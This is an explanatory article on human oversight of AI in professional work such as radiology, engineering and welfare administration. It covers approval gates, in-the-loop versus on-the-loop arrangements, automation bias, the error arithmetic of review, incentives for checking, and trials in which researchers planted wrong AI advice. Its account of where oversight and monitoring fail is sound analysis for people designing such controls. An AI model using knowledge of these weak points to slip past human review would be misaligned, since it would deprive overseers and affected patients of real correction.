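# Human oversight of AI in professional decision-making: can structured workflows guarantee human control?

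## What it means for a professional to oversee an AI

Human oversight of AI means monitoring and checking what an AI system recommends or does, and correcting it where needed. In hospitals, courts, benefit offices and engineering firms, this usually happens within a structured workflow, a fixed sequence of steps in which the AI does limited tasks and named people do or approve the others. Organisations adopt these workflows to keep decisions under human control, a term with several meanings.

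A hospital might use an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in head scans, an example that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also works through. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. If the tool can propose a diagnosis but nothing enters the patient's record until a radiologist approves it, the hospital has built an approval gate, a point that the work cannot pass until an authorised person lets it through.

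### Authority, influence and correctness

The gate gives the radiologist formal authority because a diagnosis takes effect only when she signs it. Software can enforce this reliably by blocking any unsigned entry in the record system. It can also document the approval in detail. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, includes an approval record with the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed and the exact version of the plan that the person authorised. An auditor can use such a record to work out who approved what, but not whether the approver thought about it. For example, an entry under "evidence viewed" can show that the radiologist opened the scan without showing that she read it.

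The radiologist's actual influence is the extent to which her own judgement changes which diagnosis goes into the record. If she would sign anything the tool proposed, she has full formal authority but no influence, because the hospital's records would be the same without her. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a decision without the scrutiny that could change it. Conversely, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) observes that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right of final approval. The scanning tool does this whenever its highlights determine where the radiologist looks first.

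A professional can also influence the result without making it correct. Suppose the tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The radiologist changes 49 of its answers, 30 that were wrong and 19 that were right. Her catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects, is 60 per cent. Her false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns, is 2 per cent (19 of 950). This leaves 39 errors, compared with 50 from the tool alone. Now suppose a colleague also changes 49 answers, all of which were right. His override rate, the share of all recommendations changed, is 4.9 per cent, the same as hers, but he leaves 99 errors. A hospital that counts only overrides cannot tell the two readers apart. It also needs the true diagnoses from a source other than the tool and the reader.

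*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), a framework for safety-critical engineering, states that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness". Most definitions of good oversight accordingly require more than recorded approval. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The related concept of meaningful human control instead requires that outcomes respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

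### The usual arrangements

In the hospital's arrangement, the AI drafts and a person approves. This saves the radiologist from writing every report herself, but she sees the tool's answer before she has formed her own. This AI-first order carries a known risk of anchoring, the tendency to agree more readily with a machine's decision when it arrives before one's own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring and also describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

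The hospital could instead treat the tool as a second opinion. The radiologist reads the scan and records her diagnosis before she sees the tool's result. This human-first order is a form of cognitive forcing, which is any workflow step meant to make people think before they accept advice. The radiologist must read every scan in full, but she forms her judgement before the tool's answer can influence it. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that two people can hold the same place in a process while one forms a judgement independently of the system and the other forms it through the system, and that a reviewer's value as an independent check often depends on this difference.

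Some organisations let the AI handle easy cases alone and pass hard ones to people. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a version of this for systems in which one component generates an answer and another, a verifier, scores it and sends it back for revision. Before the system goes live, human experts grade a selection of its outputs. Those grades determine how high a score an answer needs, and how many attempts the system gets, before an answer can be released without review. On a set of financial questions, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50 to 24.17 per cent as the experts graded more outputs. About 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong, below the permitted 5 per cent. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high verifier scores, either exceeded the 5 per cent limit or released answers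 for at most 1.30 per cent of the tasks.

So sorting can work, at least on that kind of question, though roughly three-quarters of the answers still went to an expert. It also changes what the experts control, because they set the standard beforehand and have no say over any single answer that meets it. If the hospital sorted its scans this way, the radiologist would never see a bleed that the tool confidently scored as absent. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases by themselves. A system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway because nobody built a way to pass the case to a person.

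In other workplaces, a person monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. The scanning tool's reports might go straight into the record while a radiologist watches them arrive and stops the doubtful ones. Gaube and colleagues separate this real-time oversight of individual outputs from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. A clinical safety officer who checks whether the tool's accuracy is falling over the months does this kind of oversight, and may never see a scan. The third kind, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties.

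Real workflows mix these arrangements. *ANASSA*, for instance, provides for automatic permission within a policy, permission with conditions, and mandatory human authorisation, depending on factors such as the likely consequences and how much the evidence conflicts.

### In, on and over the loop

People in the field usually describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. Terms such as "human in the loop" are loose. Mitchell and colleagues trace this one to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training.

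Baum and Laux propose a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process runs to a decision by default and the person can stop or change it. The difference is easy to miss on an older scale of automation levels, where the two arrangements are adjacent. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto. If a radiologist is called away, the diagnosis waits for her at level five but goes into the record at level six once the time runs out.

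By this test, a radiologist whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine her signature has become. "In the loop" describes only her causal position, so she can be in it without paying attention. Baum and Laux accept this, and treat the right position as typically necessary for effective oversight but never sufficient, since the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

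"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Some writers use it to mean the same as "on the loop", while others use it for the people above the whole process, who decide whether to use the system at all and within what limits. The second sense is close to "human-in-command" in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, where someone sets the boundaries before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves. At the hospital, the committee that decides which scans the tool may read would have this role.

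In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that in-the-loop oversight is today's default, and many expected a shift to on-the-loop oversight. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. One defence project was an exception to the expected shift because national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do.

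### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

The worry that human overseers might stop checking is much older than current AI and began with control rooms and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process industries such as chemical plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge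 remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and people can also click an approval button without checking what they are approving.

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied the problem experimentally with NASA and named it automation bias. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what the machine missed, instead of weighing the evidence independently. It produces commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. Our radiologist makes a commission error if she approves the tool's report of a bleed that is not there, and an omission error if she misses a bleed because the tool highlighted nothing.

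Skitka reported in *Automation* an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, they averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed it 3.92 times on average. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

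The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, but *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. The review concluded that training or instructions could not prevent the bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same pattern of help and harm in medicine. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 per cent. Whether an imperfect aid helps on balance therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong, which a reviewer's signature does not show.

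### What people disagree about

Few researchers dispute that automation bias exists. They differ over what an organisation can do about it.

Some argue that human control becomes real when an organisation writes down, for each step, whether AI takes part, who or what accepts its output, and what happens if the evidence falls short. Tan tried this on a 17-unit analysis of a wing spar, a main beam inside an aircraft's wing. An AI-generated program for the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks and was accepted. Later, the calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough did not meet a standard fixed in advance, so the workflow sent the affected criteria to an engineer for judgement instead of passing them. This was a single demonstration, run by Tan, who created the framework and does not claim that the demonstration proves the structure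 safe or the whole workflow dependable.

Critics regard human review as an unreliable safeguard that makes flawed systems look acceptable. Ben Green's critique of oversight policies is the best known. The underlying difficulty is that an organisation buys a system to overcome the failings of human experts and then appoints those experts to catch the system's failings. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve control while the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited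 overrides. Zheng and colleagues add that reviewers in that position may also be blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

A third group thinks that review works, but only under specific conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the critics' evidence but also cite studies in which operators caught automated errors. They argue that a reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) gives a more practical list: competence, time, information and authority. Much of the disagreement with the critics is about whether ordinary workplaces can meet these conditions at the speed and cost that made the AI attractive.

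Others doubt that oversight is best studied through the individual reviewer. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare data to issue debt notices from 2016 to 2019, strongly supports their view. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but performance targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Better training would not have changed those targets. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight grows out of relationships among professionals who consult and criticise one another, and between those professionals and both the system's developers and the people their decisions affect. The essay is theoretical and does not measure whether stronger relationships lead to more errors being caught, but it widens the inquiry. At the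 hospital, one would have to examine the reviewing radiologist, the senior colleague who audits her, the developers who may or may not hear about the tool's mistakes, and the manager who decides how many scans she must clear in an hour.

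## What a workflow can guarantee in theory

Some limits of human oversight follow from logic and arithmetic, and hold even in a workplace where everyone obeys the rules. In an engineering framework from October 2026, Tan makes several of these limits explicit by stating what the rule for each workflow step guarantees.

### Six arrangements and their guarantees

Tan divides a workflow into units small enough that one rule can cover each. An engineering report might be divided into its numbers, which software can compare with the source data, and its clarity, which an engineer has to judge. Each unit then gets one of six arrangements.

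| Arrangement | How the work gets done | What Tan's framework guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | AI produces the work and a program tests it against a written specification | Everything admitted meets the specification, if the program is sound |
| Calibrated statistical admission | AI produces the work and a score decides, with a cut-off based on expert-graded samples | At a stated confidence, errors among admitted work stay below a limit and a minimum share gets through |
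| Human judgement with AI advice | A named person makes the decision and AI material counts only as advice | An authorised person made and recorded the decision |
| Human adjudication of AI output | AI writes a draft and a named person accepts or rejects it | No draft goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance |
| Established tool | Existing, validated software does the work | The established tool produced the result, from inputs within its validated range |
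| No AI | Usually, people do the work | No AI output contributed |

The deterministic check gives the strongest assurance about individual results. If the checking program is sound, nothing that breaks the specification gets through, however unreliable the AI is. But the specification is someone's written version of what the work should achieve, and it may leave something out. For example, software could confirm that a radiology report has the right patient's name and an entry in every field, but this would not show that the patient has no bleed.

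Statistical admission, which Cho and Sun used for their financial questions, gives assurance about a population of cases. If an organisation fixes its admission rule and has experts grade the outputs that pass, it needs 299 graded outputs with no errors to be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of admitted outputs are wrong. With an error rate of 1 per cent, 299 outputs would all be correct less than 5 per cent of the time. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 outputs with no errors. The result applies only to the version of the AI that the experts graded and the kind of cases they saw. A one-off decision cannot have this guarantee because it has no population of similar cases.

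Human approval yields only what Tan calls "authorized human release". The organisation has to record who approved the work, what authority they had, what the AI contributed, which evidence they consulted and why they made the decision. An organisation can meet all these requirements and still make the wrong decision. A workflow can also require reviewers to form their own judgement first, but authorized human release does not depend on this.

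The difference matters when an organisation wants to know whether adding AI has made a step better. For an automatic gate, Tan derives a lower bound on the gain in the share of correct results:

gain ≥ a × (m − g − s)

Here *a* is the share of AI outputs that the gate admits, and *m* is the error rate the old process would have had on those same cases. Among the admitted outputs, *g* is the share that break the specification, and *s* is the share that meet it but fail the real requirement. If *a* is 80 per cent, *m* is 3 per cent, *g* is 1 per cent and *s* is 0.5 per cent, the share of correct results rises by at least 1.2 percentage points. The bound assumes that rejected cases turn out as well as they would have under the old process. It also needs the old error rate for the admitted cases specifically, because if the gate admits only easy work, the AI replaces people where they rarely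 made mistakes.

Tan offers no such bound for human approval. No rule in the approval record limits *g* when a person is the gate. Rejected cases may also turn out worse than before, because the person who redoes them has already seen the AI's answer.

### The wing-spar demonstration

Of the 17 units in Tan's wing-spar analysis, six used established tools and one used a deterministic check. The other ten depended on human decisions. In six of these, a person made the judgement with AI advice, and in four, an AI draft needed a person's approval. Tan used no statistical admission because a single spar has no population of similar cases.

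The deterministic check covered the program that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 had written for the spar's geometry. Before the run, Tan tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of a reference program, and it returned the expected result every time. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the checker is sound.

The stress calculation was a harder test of the rules. It divides the spar into a mesh of small elements, and a dependable result should barely change when the mesh becomes finer. Tan had set a limit of 5 per cent on that change. In the flange, one of the spar's main load-bearing parts, the stress measure rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9 per cent relative to the finer mesh's result. Even the higher value was only 53 per cent of the stress at which the metal yields, so a hurried reviewer might well have approved it, but the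 workflow withheld a pass. The buckling results passed under the same rules because they met both their threshold and their limit on change.

The run also exposed a gap in the specification. Tan had expected a misleading local peak where the spar is clamped and had excluded that region from the stress measure, but the troublesome peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load enters. Tan had set the rule in advance and did not adjust it to get a pass.

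Fixed rules can stop a favourable number from being accepted in place of missing evidence. The run provides much less information about the ten human units. Tan made all the human judgements and did not measure how often such judgements are correct. The run also did not include a comparison with engineers working without AI.

A workflow can be unsound even if each of its units is sound. A correct check produces a wrong answer if an earlier unit passes it wrong values. If reviewers look only at what the software does not cover, nobody examines anything missing from both the specification and the reviewers' instructions.

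### What control requires beyond authority

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out describe what a person needs to use their authority. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, do not count. Epistemic access is knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each intervention would achieve. Self-control means the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. A severely tired reviewer lacks it, as does one whose work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The first three conditions make the person morally responsible for the outcome. The fourth, fitting intentions, means they also want to reduce the risks.

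A workflow rule can meet much of the first condition. Software can ensure that a radiologist's correction replaces the tool's diagnosis in the record. Liu and Xu (2025) treat this as essential in *Human-controllable AI*, since human authority is effective only if human choices shape the final result.

Rules can affect the other three conditions only indirectly. A hospital can require training, display the original scan beside the tool's answer and limit how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift, but these measures don't guarantee that she understands or concentrates. Abolishing a bonus for speed won't necessarily make her care whether the diagnosis is right. Some rules also backfire, and Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone when they doubt they could justify changing it.

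Meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking, the responsiveness to human reasons described earlier, also covers the facts that bear on those reasons. If either had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. One image classifier failed to track the relevant facts because it distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs in its training data. Its answers were good, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A hospital's process fails in a similar way if its reports would be the same whatever the radiologist saw in the scan.

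Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Suppose the developers know the scanning tool misses small bleeds but assume radiologists bear the responsibility, while the radiologists accept the responsibility but overestimate the tool. Nobody then meets the condition, even if the hospital's documents name a responsible person for every scan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

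Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven objected to another author's argument that autonomous weapons would remain under human control as long as commanders followed a targeting procedure such as NATO's. They argued that an official duty to assess a weapon's capabilities does not make a commander able to assess them, or give the commander a sense of responsibility for what the weapon does. Their account is less demanding in another respect, because the person who meets the tracing condition may be a designer who never sees an individual case. It also separates control from correctness, because under their account a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it.

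A rule could require tests of these conditions. A hospital might feed altered scans into its process to see whether the final reports change, and ask the responsible staff about the tool's weaknesses. Such tests take much more work than inspecting documents. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same difficulty with the EU's AI Act. They note that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take considerable resources.

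### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer who meets all of these conditions still makes mistakes. For a yes-or-no decision, three rates determine how many errors remain after review. Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *h* of the AI's errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct answers, so

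final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The radiologist in the earlier example had a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent. The table compares her work with that of a reviewer who changes 5 per cent of answers at random, for one tool that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and another that is wrong in 1 per cent.

| Per 1,000 cases | AI errors | Errors missed | Correct answers spoiled | Errors after review | Override rate |
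|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, AI wrong in 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Radiologist, AI wrong in 1% | 10 | 4 | 19.8 | 23.8 | 2.6% |
| Random overrides, AI wrong in 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 | 5.0% |

The random reviewer almost doubles the number of errors. With the better tool, the radiologist also adds errors overall. She is as skilled as before, but she now has only 10 errors to find and 990 correct answers that she could wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. For her review to do so, the AI must be wrong in more than about 3.2 per cent of cases.

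This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine some do more harm than others. Suppose the better tool has called 1,000 scans clear and ten of them contain a bleed. The radiologist finds six of the ten and raises about 20 false alarms. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, her review reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 100 false alarms to about 60, even though it increases the number of errors from ten to about 24.

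The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, which may not be true when there are more than two possible answers. In the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who detects an AI error has to redo the task and may fail. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who notices 60 per cent of errors corrects only 45 per cent, and would leave about 47 errors in the first row of the table instead of 39.

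### Sensitivity and threshold

The radiologist in the table did not adjust to the better tool, but she could have become more reluctant to overrule it. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, shows how much this would help. Her results depend on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell the tool's wrong answers from its right ones, and her threshold, which is how much evidence of an error she needs before she overrules the tool. A lower threshold raises both her catch rate and her false override rate. She can improve one without worsening the other only if her sensitivity increases.

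Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is z(*h*) − z(*f*), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The radiologist's *d′* is about 2.3. The random reviewer's is zero because he is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. No threshold would make him useful.

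The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally harmful, the radiologist should overrule a tool with error rate *e* only when the evidence is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio is 19 for the tool with a 5 per cent error rate and 99 for the one with a 1 per cent rate. In the usual version of the theory, where the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would leave her with about 35 errors on the first tool and about 9 on the second. Her review of the better tool therefore need not do harm, but to avoid harm she has to let about 80 per cent of its errors stand, and her thousand reviews reduce the total by roughly one error.

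Some deference to an accurate AI is therefore reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that the best reviewer uses two thresholds for how much evidence the answer itself needs, depending on what the system reported. A radiologist should need less evidence to diagnose a bleed when the tool has flagged one. Frequent agreement with the AI does not by itself show that she is rubber-stamping.

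In practice, AI recommendations can change how much evidence people require without making their judgements more accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others received yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some of these groups also got explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore evidence but received no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Those who only explored evidence needed about as much as people who worked alone. People who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing sets with the theme from sets without it, but their knowledge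 had no effect on how much evidence they required.

The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result may not apply to professionals. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the lower threshold was not necessarily worse, but the result does show that a test of accuracy can miss a change in the kind of mistakes people make.

### Why a better AI weakens the reason to check

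If a thousand reviews prevent one error, a reviewer may reasonably wonder whether they are worth the time. In the simplest case, checking pays only if

e × h × L > C

where *L* is the loss from an uncorrected error and *C* is the cost of one check. Suppose an error costs £1,000 and a check takes £10 worth of the reviewer's time. With a catch rate of 60 per cent and an AI that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, each check is worth £30. If the AI is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the check is worth £6 and no longer pays. False overrides weaken the case for checking further.

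The value of a check to the reviewer also depends on how much of the loss she bears. If the £1,000 loss falls on the hospital and she feels only a tenth of it, a check is worth £3 to her even with the worse AI. Huang and colleagues model this mismatch between worker and employer. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI, or give it to the AI and check the result, while the employer judges only by outcomes. The worker's best choice is usually to hand over all of the tasks or none, so a slight change in the AI's accuracy or the worker's ability to check can cause an abrupt switch between the two. Workers who are good at checking can become more valuable to the employer once they have AI, while some who are bad at it become less valuable, even though they act rationally and have no mistaken beliefs about the AI.

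An approval gate removes part of this choice, because the organisation has already given the task to the AI. The reviewer still decides how much effort to put into checking. In the model, that effort falls as AI errors become rarer, and with the simple checking costs in the paper's worked example it can fall to zero. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly finds that accepting an AI's answer can be rational even for someone who would be more accurate alone, if the gain is not worth the effort. An observer could easily mistake this for automation bias, but a warning about bias would not change whether the effort is worthwhile. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

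In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rare. Under the simplest schemes, with a fixed reward per correct answer and risk-neutral workers, the minimum rises in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate, so a fall in errors from 5 to 1 per cent multiplies it by five. Random spot checks do not avoid the problem, since someone who approves everything will nearly always pass them.

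Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and pays a bonus for each one that the worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however accurate the AI is. Workers must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones. The main application is data labelling, where a wrong answer harms nobody immediately. A hospital would have to make sure no planted diagnosis stayed in a patient's record. But it may need the bonus less. A radiologist who cares about her patients already counts harm to them as her own loss, so fitting intentions make *L* larger in this model.

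### When a second check helps

An organisation that distrusts a single review can add a second. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. Of 50 errors, 8 remain after both reviews, compared with 20 after one. This calculation is valid only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch errors the first one missed as any others.

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can fail this requirement, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 90 per cent of 25 easy errors and 30 per cent of 25 hard ones. Both still catch 60 per cent overall, but now 12 or 13 errors get past the pair. If the second reviewer trusts the first one's signature, all 20 errors that the first reviewer missed get through.

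A second reviewer also adds false overrides if either person can change an answer alone. If each wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct answers, two independent reviewers wrongly change about 38 of the 950. With the 8 errors they miss, about 46 answers are wrong, compared with 39 after one reviewer. If both must agree before an answer changes, they catch only 36 per cent of the AI's errors but wrongly change almost no correct answers, and about 32 errors remain. The better rule again depends on which kind of mistake does more harm.

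Using a second AI as the checker raises the same problem. Tan cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was high among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models may therefore agree because they made the same mistake.

The radiologist and her tool are also two checks on the same scan. Her catch rate covers only the scans the tool gets wrong, so her accuracy when she reads alone does not determine it. If faint bleeds are hard for both of them to detect, she will miss many of those the tool missed. Seeing the tool's answer first can make their errors overlap more because, as Sterz and colleagues note, an early answer draws attention to the evidence that agrees with it. She may then repeat the tool's mistake on a scan she would have read correctly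 by herself.

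## Experiments on whether professionals catch wrong recommendations

A hospital can rarely tell from its own records how many of an AI's mistakes its reviewers catch, because it does not know the true diagnosis in every case. Experimenters therefore use cases with known answers. They show professionals AI advice that is right on some cases and wrong on others, and count how often the professionals follow it. Some experimenters use the AI's own mistakes, while others insert errors so that they have enough wrong advice to study and can randomly assign who receives it. Nearly all the participants so far have been doctors.

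The most informative experiments record each participant's answer before showing them the AI's advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who were wrong at first adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the AI misled a doctor or the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

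### Trials with planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had only simulated. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent, and for very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions.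 *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small 2026 simulation in breast imaging, also found that more training protected readers, though its participants worked from written descriptions instead of images.

Later trials put errors into advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice, and the gap was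 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The group given errors ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

The 14-point gap probably understates the effect of each wrong recommendation. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gap came from the three flawed ones, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors could not have misled the rest. But the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked alone, so the trial does not show how much worse bad advice is than none. The same limitation applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0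 per cent when it did not.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimated how often doctors would make the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and produced diagnoses, which the physicians could see in only some of the consultations. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8 per cent of consultations where they could see its suggestions and 38.8 per cent where they could not. So roughly two-thirds of what looked like deference was probably mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The cases were deliberately hard, which makes shared mistakes more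 likely.

Some of the deference has little to do with AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. A hospital therefore cannot assume that wrong advice from a human would mislead its doctors any less than wrong advice from an AI.

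Warnings attached to individual cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were averages from three language models of different families, so the traffic light is a second AI check. Researchers wrote the trial's errors into ChatGPT's answers, and there is no particular reason for other models to share those errors. Other models may well share ChatGPT's own errors, however, so the check may work less well in practice than in the trial.

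### Citations and explanations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on when doctors resist wrong advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first recorded an answer alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The invitations did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

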